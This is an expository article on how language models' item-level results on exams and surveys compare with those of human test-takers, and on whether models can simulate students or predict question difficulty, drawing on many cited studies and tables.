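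Large models can appear to match more able children for a similar reason. If a model never chooses an option that some children choose, the divergence is infinite. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues added one trillionth to every share. If a model is right in all ten runs and the children's errors all fall on one distractor, the divergence is about 5.0 when 80% of the children are right and about 1.2 when 95% are. These values depend heavily on the tiny number added, but a model that is always correct will look closer to the more able children whichever distractor the children choose.

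Mental rotation is the clearest case where a low divergence doesn't indicate shared mistakes. Each item has only two options, so everyone who gets it wrong chooses the same wrong answer. A model that guesses has a divergence of just 0.02 from children who are right 60% of the time.

Calculating the divergence among the wrong options alone would remove the effect of accuracy. Each item would need at least three options, enough mistakes from both the model and the children, and more than ten runs. If a small model's errors were then closer to those of less able children than an even spread of errors was, the model would be making some of the same mistakes as those children, not just a similar number.

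## When item differences come from the test setup

Comparing people and models item by item assumes that the pattern of right answers reflects what the test-takers know. But a question's wording, the lettering of its options or a picture the model can't read may cause the model to miss a question that pupils find easy. The model may also get a hard question right because the answer was in its training data. The response matrix records only 0s and 1s, so these cases look the same in it as differences in knowledge.

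### The same question in two languages

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, gave four models 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering. Each model answered every question once in the original Persian and once in an English translation.

| Model | Correct in English (%) | Correct in Persian (%) | Questions right only in English | Questions right only in Persian | Share that changed (%) |
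|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 34 | 28 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 78.3 | 30 | 29 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 48 | 37 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 37 | 38 | 17.3 |

The total scores changed by at most 2.5 percentage points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The kappa between a model's answers in the two languages, calculated from these counts, is only 0.52 to 0.60. Agreement among the four models, measured with a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers, was 0.47. Switching languages therefore changed which questions were answered correctly almost as much as switching models did.

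Poor translation is unlikely to be the main cause, because only five of the 433 questions changed in the same direction for at least three of the four models. However, each version was run once, so the changes combine the effect of language with ordinary variation between runs. A second Persian run would separate the two. Language would explain most of the changes if the two Persian runs differed on 3% of the questions, but almost none if they also differed on 15%.

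This instability is a baseline for comparing models with people. If a person and a model differ on 20% of questions, and the model's own results change on 17% when the test is given in another language, little of that 20% can be attributed to a difference in knowledge.

A single word can create a difference between students and models on an item. On the relativity test, GPT-5.2 nearly always failed item 1 until the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached". Tufino and colleagues had given the students the test in Italian, so no student saw the word "comoving". Both Gemini models solved the item every time with either word, which also suggests that the physics was not why GPT-5.2 failed.

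Some tests now include several versions of each question. Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, has 136 families of four prompts, each made up of one question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time. This standard is stricter than ordinary accuracy, so a fair comparison would require people to answer all four versions too.

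### A map of models and items

The Rasch model has no way to express that one model does better on some items and another on others. The latent space item response model adds a term for this:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty − distance

Every model and every item has a position on a two-dimensional map. The positions, abilities and difficulties are estimated together from the response matrix. For two models of ability 1 and an item of difficulty 0, the Rasch model predicts a 73% chance of success for each. If the first model is 0.5 units from the item on the map and the second is 2 units away, their chances fall to 62% and 27%. The second model may have the better chance on an item elsewhere on the map.

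Luo and colleagues fitted this model to the answers that 1,348 language models gave to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard items. The dataset includes OpenBuddy and Smaug, the two 70B models that were seven right answers apart but good at different tasks. Their distances to many items differ, as expected if they have different strengths.

But items on the map also cluster by their correct answer. In a task about following directions, the 145 items whose answer is "No" form one group and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" form another. The most extreme results come from a logic task called Web of Lies, where BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their accuracies are 49% and 51%. A program that always answered "Yes" and one that always answered "No" would give the same answers as these two models without reading the questions.

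To measure such tendencies, Luo and colleagues added a term for how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer, such as "Yes" or "B", is correct. They then ranked the models with and without this term, leaving all the other estimates unchanged:

| | Phi-3-mini variant | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 5,761 | 3,253 | 3,239 |
| Average answer effect (log-odds) | +0.84 | −1.30 |
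| Rank with the answer effect | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without it | 814 | 97 |

The two models' total scores differ by 14 right answers, but on 2,158 items one model is right and the other is wrong. These changes in rank are unusually large. The median model moved 61 places.

DeepSeek's true rank may not be 97th. Questions with the answer "No" may differ in content from those with the answer "Yes", so the answer effect can include real differences in skill. A separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 questions gives another reason for caution. It compared rankings based on the letters of the options with a ranking based on the options' full text, shown without letters. For 17 of the models, the rank correlation with the text ranking fell from 0.98 before the statistical adjustment to 0.88 after it, so the adjustment moved the results away from those of the format without letters.

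The same experiment shows that scoring can change which items a model appears to know. With one prompt asking which animal is a mammal, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the labels "(A)" to "(D)" or of the full answers, such as "bottlenose dolphin". When the labels were scored, clustering of items by correct answer rose by 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete clustering. Printing the labels without scoring them had little effect.

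A fixed preference for certain letters is only part of the explanation. When Luo and colleagues changed the labels but left the options in place, the models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label 19% of the time. Since each option kept its position, this test can't show whether the models were following its content or its position.

A researcher comparing people with a model can start by grouping the items by correct letter. If the model leads by 20 points where the answer is A and trails by 20 where it is C, and the topics are evenly mixed, the letters are a more likely cause than knowledge. Rotating the options tests this, because a gap due to knowledge should stay with the question when its correct letter changes. Luo and colleagues' data include no people, but the same kind of map could include answer sheets from both people and models.

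### Unread pictures and missing answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 77% of the Iranian computer engineering questions correctly but 64% of the electrical engineering questions. The gap seems to come from figures rather than weaker knowledge of electrical engineering. Figures appeared in 61% of the electrical questions and less than a quarter of the computer questions. On questions without figures, all four models scored between 80% and 87% in both fields. A figure cut the odds of a right answer by 70%. After adjusting for this, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad found no clear difference between the fields.

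The study has no results for human candidates, who may also find the questions with figures harder. The penalty is a difference between models and people only to the extent that it is larger for models. Replacing a figure with a description in words, as Polverini and Gregorcic did for the question about the lift, helps show whether the model lacks the knowledge or only misreads the figure.

A model may also fail to receive a picture. Zeinfeld and colleagues attached each whole test to the prompt as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers. They counted skipped questions as wrong, as they did for students. A 0 on a diagram item in the chemistry test can therefore mean that the chatbot misunderstood the chemistry, misread the diagram or gave no answer.

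A model's results can depend heavily on the test file, as a reporter's test of three AI tools on South Korea's university entrance exam shows. For *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) uploaded the English reading and mathematics papers as PDFs. Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not recover a chart and a graph from the files. The free version of ChatGPT got 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right, got two wrong and marked 12 as unconfirmed. Its accuracy is 70% if the unconfirmed answers count as wrong, but 94% if they are excluded. Claude Opus 5.5 received the formulas as garbled text, converted the pages to images and answered everything correctly. Settings and tools differed, so these results do not rank the three.

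Refusals and technical faults also leave some questions unanswered. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson gave 37 models 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. About 8% of the responses contained no usable answer, mostly because of empty outputs, safety refusals and software failures. The researchers kept only the 29 models with answers to at least 95% of the questions. If a model refuses a question about toxins, counting the refusal as an error would make the model look ignorant of toxicology. Coding missing answers separately avoids this, and reporting accuracy with and without them shows how much they affect the score.

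### Questions seen in training

Training exposure has the opposite effect, making a model appear to have a skill when it has only memorised an answer. The strongest protection is a test that has never been public, such as Tufino and colleagues' relativity test. Even the paper validating that test appeared after the models' training data ended. The test covers standard textbook physics, so the models had surely seen similar problems, but so had the students.

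If a test is already public, researchers can compare older questions with newer ones. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad found no clear difference between the 2024 and 2025 exams. The odds of a right answer in 2025 were 0.94 times those in 2024, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.30. For a model that scored 75% in 2024, that interval runs from a drop of 8 points to a rise of 5. Both exams were public when the experiment ran in October 2025, and the researchers had not switched off web search. The models could have learned or looked up the answers to both, so the comparison is weak evidence about exposure.

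Human results make this kind of check much more informative. In Wigbels and colleagues' test of general knowledge, for example, the small Qwen model did worse on the unpublished questions, and only the people's scores show that those questions were not simply harder. Another check is to change the numbers in a problem so that the old answer becomes wrong. A model that still gives the old answer has probably memorised it.

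New exams avoid the problem for a short time. Jung's test took place within days of the Korean exam, before its questions could have entered the models' training data. Web search still has to be turned off, because solutions to a national exam appear online quickly.

### When a model makes no mistakes

If a model gets every item right, its item difficulties don't vary, so they can't be correlated with people's. This now happens often when leading models take exams written for people. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a reasoning model that answered every question correctly on the admission test for American law schools. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 of Jung's questions right. Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored 100% on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*.

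AI models do not always get perfect scores on entrance exams. Cumhuriyet's *YKS'yi yapay zekaya çözdürdüler* (2026), a Turkish newspaper article, reports that an AI made 11 errors on Turkey's university entrance exam and struggled with mathematics. *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, tested eight models on the national college entrance exam, and the best science total was 708 out of 750.

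The models lost some marks in China for reasons that had little to do with knowledge. Teachers grading the papers took a point off the best essay for its length, and correct solutions could lose marks for working if they used methods outside the syllabus. Comparing the models' marks with pupils' marks would partly measure how well each group follows the exam's conventions.

A near-perfect score also makes a table of item gaps misleading. Gemini 3 Flash answered 17 of the 21 relativity items correctly in every run, so its lead over the students on each of these items is 100% minus the students' score. It led by 70 points on an item that 30% of students solved and by 14 points on one that 86% solved. These leads differ only because the students' scores differ, so we can't use them to tell which of these items are harder for the model.

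More runs can uncover rare mistakes. Thirty right answers in 30 runs are compatible with an error rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence, while 300 out of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. Harder questions can also uncover mistakes, but some may be too hard for any model to answer. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis, 85 of the 513 expert questions were not solved by any of the 29 models, so the researchers had to drop them. Comparing item difficulties requires questions that both people and models sometimes get wrong.

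### How many test-takers repeated runs are worth

A standard formula for grouped data estimates how many independent test-takers a set of repeated runs is worth:

effective number = answer sheets / (1 + (runs per model − 1) × correlation between runs)

The correlation here is between two runs of the same model on the same item, across the population of models. If six chatbots each complete 20 runs, producing 120 answer sheets, a correlation of 0.9 gives an effective number of 6.6 test-takers, and a correlation of 0.5 still gives only 11.4. The 120 sheets would count as 120 test-takers only if runs of the same chatbot were no more alike than runs of different chatbots.

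This correction applies to claims about chatbots in general. Runs are the right unit of analysis for testing whether one particular model reliably solves an item, because they can be independent draws from that model's answers, as *From Prompts to Constructs* points out. Tufino and colleagues note that recent work has used as few as 10 runs per item because models tend to repeat the same answer.

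The small variation between runs can also mislead researchers planning a study. Lin warns that putting it into a standard sample-size formula makes a handful of observations look sufficient.

Repeated questions create a second kind of dependence. The Iranian study has 866 responses per model but only 433 different questions. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad resampled whole questions and got a margin of error of 3.3 points for GPT-5's accuracy, compared with 2.7 points if they had treated all 866 responses as independent.

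Models are also inexpensive to run, so researchers can easily try many prompts and settings. A researcher who tests 22 items for differences between humans and a model under each of five prompts makes 110 comparisons. Five or six of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Lin therefore recommends deciding in advance which comparisons count and how to control false positives.

### What a sound comparison controls for

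Which parts of the test setup to control depends on the purpose of the test. An exam board that wants to know how much a chatbot could help a cheating student should test it with web search, the original figures and the format the student would use. The board should count a misread diagram as a failure. A researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot understands chemistry has to separate errors in reading the diagram from errors in chemistry.

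To compare what people and models know, researchers should give both the same questions in the same language, with web search off and preferably before the questions become public. They should also check that the model received every figure, and count missing answers separately from wrong ones. They need to fix and report the model's settings, because the effects of those settings differ from item to item. When GPT-5.2's reasoning effort went from medium to high on the relativity test, its accuracy rose from 60% to 90% on item 15 but fell from 63% to 50% on item 20.

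Wording and option order are best varied together. Imagine an item that 60% of pupils solve, whatever the version, and a model that takes four versions of it 20 times each:

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original option order | 95% | 90% |
| Rotated option order | 35% | 40% |

On the original version, the model leads the pupils by 35 points. Across all four versions, it averages 65% and leads by only 5 points. The wording hardly affects the model's score, but the order of the options does, so the original lead is poor evidence that the model knows the topic better than the pupils do. If the model had scored between 90% and 95% on all four versions, neither wording nor option order could have explained its lead.

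The gap between pupils and models on an item should also be larger than the gap between two samples of pupils. A claim about models in general needs a margin of error based on the number of models. If pupils and models differ in overall ability, the result depends on which anchor items the researcher uses to match them.

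## Whether models can stand in for human test-takers

Matching average scores do the most harm when a test developer tries out new questions on models instead of people. Developers use trials to discard unsuitable questions and make versions of an exam equally difficult. Trials on people are expensive and can leak questions before the exam. Using models would avoid both problems, but if they match people's average score while getting different questions wrong, two versions can look equally difficult when they aren't for people.

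### A reading test with the right average

In *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026) simulated a 30-question English reading test that 671 people had already taken. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, to fill in 671 answer sheets as learners at five levels of English, in the same proportions as the real test-takers. They also gave it a syllabus with the vocabulary and grammar for each level.

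| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 56.8% | 55.4% |
| Standard deviation of scores | 19.7 points | 19.9 points |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Right answers to question 6 | 38% | 84% |
| Right answers to question 27 | 79% | 34% |

Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, or how consistently the questions on a test separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A value close to 1 means high consistency. A developer who saw only the first three rows would think the simulation had worked. Even the average scores at each level of English were within 2.5 points of the real ones.

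On individual questions, however, the simulated and human percentages of correct answers differed by 15 points on average and had a correlation of only 0.45 (both calculated from the published table). The accuracy of GPT-4's simulated learners fell steadily during the test, from 78% on the first 12 questions to 34% on the last 11, while people's fell from 67% to 53%. Ranking the questions by their position in the test would have given a correlation of 0.42, so the simulation provided almost no information about difficulty beyond the order of the questions.

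An earlier run without the syllabus also had a realistic standard deviation and alpha. But its facilities all lay between 50% and 59%, about the variation chance would produce if every question were equally hard. Much like the shuffled Eedi pupils, the run produced plausible scores but no information about the questions.

### Predicted and experienced difficulty

Researchers can estimate a question's difficulty by asking a model how hard people will find it, or by having a group of models answer it and counting how many get it wrong. Li and colleagues compared these two measures, predicted and experienced difficulty, for 21 models.

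The researchers used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams, and 2,723 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. For predicted difficulty, each model rated how hard a question was after seeing it with the correct answer. For experienced difficulty, the models answered the questions without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the results. The table gives the rank correlations between these measures and difficulty for real test-takers.

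| Exam | Predicted, average of 21 models | Predicted, best model | Experienced by the 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.28 | – | 0.28 |

A rank correlation of 0.28 is of little practical use. If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, a ranking with that correlation would identify the harder of two random questions 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that experienced difficulty matches people even less well than predicted difficulty. This is true compared with the best models, such as GPT-4.1, whose predictions averaged 0.44, but not compared with the average model, because old, small models such as Llama 2 lower the average for predictions.

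How hard people found a question is a poor guide to whether models will fail it, mainly because the models made too few mistakes. For 76% of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so those questions differ only in whether zero, one or two models failed. Even among the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were solved by nine in ten models. Questions that people found easy but most models failed were very rare. The chatbots' failures on easy chemistry and physics questions often involved diagrams, and Li and colleagues had removed the SAT reading and writing questions that depended on figures.

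When models predicted difficulty, their ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale, so they overestimated what students could do. The ratings also agreed more closely with each other than with the human results, although Li and colleagues show this only in heatmaps and give no average. Shared errors limit what a developer can gain by combining models, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ. Averaging the ratings of the best 14 models raised the correlation on SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models then lowered it. On the medical exam, the predictions got worse as soon as other models were added to the best one.

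A model's difficulty ratings also only weakly predict which questions the model itself gets wrong. Models rated a question they had got wrong as harder than one they had got right only 56% of the time on average, and 67% of the time for GPT-5. The two measures are therefore largely separate, and evidence that a model does well on one doesn't show that it does well on the other.

Li and colleagues also tried to make the models fail more often, with prompts such as "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency." These prompts lowered accuracy in only 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam, usually by about one percentage point. GPT-5 fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, while GPT-4.1 improved from 88.8% to 91.5% on SAT reading and writing. Prompting half of a simulated class to act as weak students would therefore have produced almost no weak students.

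Student prompts were more useful for predictions. Averaging each model's ratings over the different student prompts raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise, since no single student prompt helped reliably.

### Whether stronger models are more like people

Studies disagree about whether stronger models are better substitutes for people, largely because they give the models different tasks.

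Stronger models tend to be worse substitutes for human test-takers when they simply answer the questions. In *The answer may vary*, Buhl (2025) gave 60 anaesthesiology questions to clinical fellows (doctors in specialist training) and to five models, each of which answered the full set 100 times. The fellows averaged 57% and the models between 58% and 85%. For three models, the share of right answers to each question correlated with the fellows' share at 0.28 or 0.29. The two highest-scoring models showed no correlation. None of the five could predict how well a question separates strong fellows from weak ones.

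With 60 questions, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.50, so Buhl's study alone can't establish that the stronger models did worse. But we would expect them to do worse when mistakes become rare, and mistakes have become much rarer since. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five models gave 1,000 answers to 100 questions and made 23 mistakes, all on 12 of the questions. On each of the five questions missed more than once, all the wrong answers were the same option. A developer could hardly estimate the difficulty of 100 questions from errors on 12 of them, and adding more models that make the same mistakes would not help much.

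Stronger models have mostly been better at predicting how difficult questions are for people. In Li and colleagues' study, the average correlation rose from 0.04 for Llama 2 7B to 0.44 for GPT-4.1, although GPT-5 reached only 0.34. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* includes a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which rated 201 of the same 667 medical questions. Its correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5 on the full set and 0.25 for the best system in a 2024 competition on the same 201 questions. Medical questions are especially hard to judge from their text because their writers follow rules against irrelevant detail, misleading hints and complicated wording, which removes many of the visible signs of difficulty.

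When models play students of different abilities, the results depend heavily on the model. Small models often did better than large ones in the 2024 persona experiments, and *Take Out Your Calculators* reaches a similar conclusion for mathematics, though its detailed results are less consistent. On grade 8 questions, the correlation between simulated classes' results and the share of real pupils who answered each question correctly was 0.61 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.62 for Qwen 2.5 32B, although Gemma could solve only 72% of the study's questions and Qwen 93%. Llama 3.1 8B could solve 81% but reached a correlation of only 0.44. On grade 12 questions, Gemma did better than Qwen, with 0.74 to Qwen's 0.51. Weakness in mathematics may help a model play a struggling pupil, but it isn't enough on its own.

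Strong models do badly at this task partly because a label such as "weak student" doesn't specify what the student can't do, so a model that can answer the questions has no guidance on which ones to miss. With more guidance, the model's strength can become an advantage.

### Simulated students with specific skills

Simulated groups often have the wrong average ability, usually because the models are too accurate, and their spread of ability is too narrow. To correct these faults, Zhou and colleagues told each model which of five fraction skills a student had mastered. Without these skill profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched off produced the same pattern of right and wrong answers in 98% of its 536 runs. The standard deviation of its estimated abilities was 0.03, compared with 1.00 for the real students.

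The prompt told the model to act as an experienced mathematics teacher and predict exactly what a given student would write. The method therefore combines the two kinds of difficulty. The model makes predictions, as in a difficulty rating, but it predicts individual answers, and the researchers estimate difficulty from these as if students had written them. A strong model can use its knowledge of subtracting fractions to work out what a student who cannot borrow from a whole number would do, instead of having to suppress that knowledge. This may be why models with reasoning did best, although Zhou and colleagues did not compare different roles. The prompt without skill profiles also used the teacher role, which wasn't enough on its own.

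The results for two of the eight model configurations show how much the benefit varied. In the "equal mix", all skill profiles were equally likely, and in the "real mix", they occurred in the proportions estimated for the real students.

| | No profiles | Equal mix | Real mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning** | | | |
| Standard deviation of ability (students: 1.00) | 0.22 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
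| Overlap with students' abilities | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation of item difficulties | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Typical error in difficulty (RMSE) | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | | | |
| Standard deviation of ability (students: 1.00) | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Overlap with students' abilities | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of item difficulties | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Typical error in difficulty (RMSE) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

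The overlap is the area shared by the two curves of estimated ability, and it ranges from 0 (no shared area) to 1 (identical curves). The profiles greatly improved the spread of ability, the order of the questions and the difficulty estimates for Gemini. They slightly improved the overlap for Qwen but made the order of the questions worse.

Qwen's answers varied with the student profiles. Across all eight configurations, the simulated students' average scores for each profile correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 with the scores expected of real students with that profile. But the scores could be far too high or too low. Qwen's students with all five skills were only about as able as the average real student. Students simulated by Mistral Small 3.2 scored about four points too low on the 15-question test, and those simulated by DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning scored almost three points too high.

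These errors determine whether knowing the real mix of skills helps. DeepSeek's overlap was 0.84 with an equal mix, the highest in the study, but fell to 0.71 with the real mix. About a third of the simulated students now had all five skills, and DeepSeek was already making its students too successful.

The real mix is also a best case, because Zhou and colleagues estimated it from the same 536 students whose results they were trying to reproduce. A developer with untested questions would have to rely on an earlier group or an expert's guess. The equal mix is a fairer test, since it requires only a list of skills. Gemini 3.0 Flash still did well with it, but an error of 1.3 units is large. If half of a group of equal ability can solve a question, an error that size would mean predicting that either 21% or 79% can.

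The study is also limited to 15 questions on one topic, from a dataset that researchers have used for decades and that the models may have seen in training. Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once. Even the most varied simulation produced only half as many answer patterns as the students, probably because a list of five skills leaves out smaller differences between students.

### A survey with almost no lowest answers

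Song and Hong looked at what would happen if a developer acted on simulated data. They compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 personas on 14 questions about digital skills, seven on computers and seven on mobile devices. Respondents rated their ability to do tasks such as sending a file without help, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Because these are self-ratings and not a knowledge test, there are no right answers, and people can misjudge their own skills.

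| | People, computers | Personas, computers | People, mobile | Personas, mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Respondents choosing it every time | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Average skill, in units above the average question | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The personas matched people's demographics but included no one with very low skills. Among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86% chose "not at all" for every computer question, but none of the corresponding personas did.

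The formula for Cronbach's alpha explains why it stayed high. For a test with k questions,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of total scores)

For people, the ratio of variances on the seven computer questions was about 0.17. For the personas, the two variances shrank by similar amounts, to 45% and 41% of the human values, so the ratio rose only to 0.19. Alpha therefore fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, even though the personas' answers lacked much of the real variation between people.

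The missing answers would have changed two decisions, the first being how many answer categories to use. The simulated data had so few answers in the lowest category that the statistical model for the computer questions could not produce a stable result. The usual remedy is to merge the two lowest categories, and the simulated data looked fine after that. But merging them in the human data would nearly double the share of people with the lowest possible score on the computer questions, to 26%, and the survey could no longer distinguish these people from one another.

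Another decision is whether the questions suit the respondents' level. The personas found the computer questions so easy that a developer would have added only harder ones. With the human data, the developer would also have added easier questions, or perhaps a preliminary question about whether someone uses a computer at all. For mobile devices, a developer would add harder questions with either set of data, but only the human data show a group at the bottom of the scale. A third decision is which questions to review because their answers fit the statistical model poorly, and this came out much the same with either set of data.

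Song and Hong tried three remedies. Removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes and reversing the order of the categories had almost no effect. Adding details about each persona's access to and use of technology raised the share of lowest answers to about 1.3%, still less than a tenth of the human share, so missing information was only part of the problem. Among personas described as not having used the internet in the past month, the model chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer questions, compared with 78% for real people in the same position. It usually chose the second-lowest category instead.

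The study covers only one model, at a low reasoning setting. A simulated knowledge test might also underrepresent the weakest students, but a survey of self-reported skills can't establish that. Developers can check for the problem by counting how many simulated test-takers get the lowest possible score, which alpha and the average don't reveal.

### Asking which of two questions is harder

The most encouraging results come from asking models to compare the difficulty of questions instead of answering them. In *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026) took 60 questions from each of six areas of primary-school mathematics on a Dutch learning platform. More than 300 pupils had answered each question. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen 3 then judged which question pupils would find harder in each of the 1,770 possible pairs per area.

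The Bradley–Terry statistical model turned these judgments into a difficulty scale. It has the same form as the Rasch model, with the difficulty of a second question in place of the test-taker's ability. If question A is one unit harder than question B, a language model has a 73% chance of judging A harder. The difficulties are the values that best fit all the judgments together, so a few inconsistent judgments have little effect on them.

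| Method | Average rank correlation with pupils' difficulty |
|---|---|
| Rating one question at a time | 0.49 |
| Rating, using the model's probabilities | 0.63 |
| Rating, using probabilities and two example questions | 0.67 |
| Comparing pairs | 0.73 |

Simple ratings did worst, partly because the models had to estimate the share of pupils who would succeed to one decimal place, which allows only 11 values for 60 questions and produces many ties. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, breaks these ties. For example, a model that gives 60% probability to a rating of 0.7 and 40% to 0.8 gets a combined rating of 0.74. The rise from 0.49 to 0.63 shows that models contain more information about difficulty than their stated ratings do.

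The models' pair comparisons came close to the accuracy of human experts, though experts vary widely. In the earlier studies that Kolesnikova and colleagues review, correlations for individual experts ranged from almost 0 to about 0.85, and pooled judgments in the more successful studies reached 0.70 to 0.87. The models' comparisons reached about 0.84 for addition and subtraction, but only 0.62 for text problems. The high results may be partly due to how simple the questions were. Larger numbers usually make a sum harder, and Kolesnikova and colleagues did not test how well a simple rule such as counting digits would do.

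Comparisons also have an advantage on harder material, though they are less accurate there. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, comparing pairs was the most consistent method for questions from two medical exams. Combining these comparisons with other information gave correlations of 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as Claude Opus 5's direct ratings. Adding the answers of 13 models that took the exams brought only small gains that could be due to chance. For medical questions, then, models' predictions of difficulty are more useful than their own mistakes. The comparisons came from open models that an exam board can run on its own computers, so it would not have to send secret questions to an outside company.

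A trial with about seven pupils would match the models' average correlation of 0.73. This estimate is based on Wright's standard error of 0.20 units for 150 test-takers and an assumed standard deviation of 1 for true difficulties. On the same basis, it would take about 14 people to match the result for addition and one or two to match the medical results, while a trial with 150 people would reach a correlation of 0.98. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that model judgments can't replace a trial.

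Models' predictions can still make trials more efficient. A correlation of 0.73 implies that they order about three pairs of questions in four correctly, which is good enough to choose which of 1,000 draft questions to try out first if the developer mainly needs hard ones. Statistical methods can also combine a prediction with the first few human answers, which helps most when those answers are scarce. But pair comparisons give only relative difficulty, so they can't predict how many pupils will solve a question. Kolesnikova and colleagues suggest adding some questions of known difficulty to the comparisons to put the new ones on the same scale.
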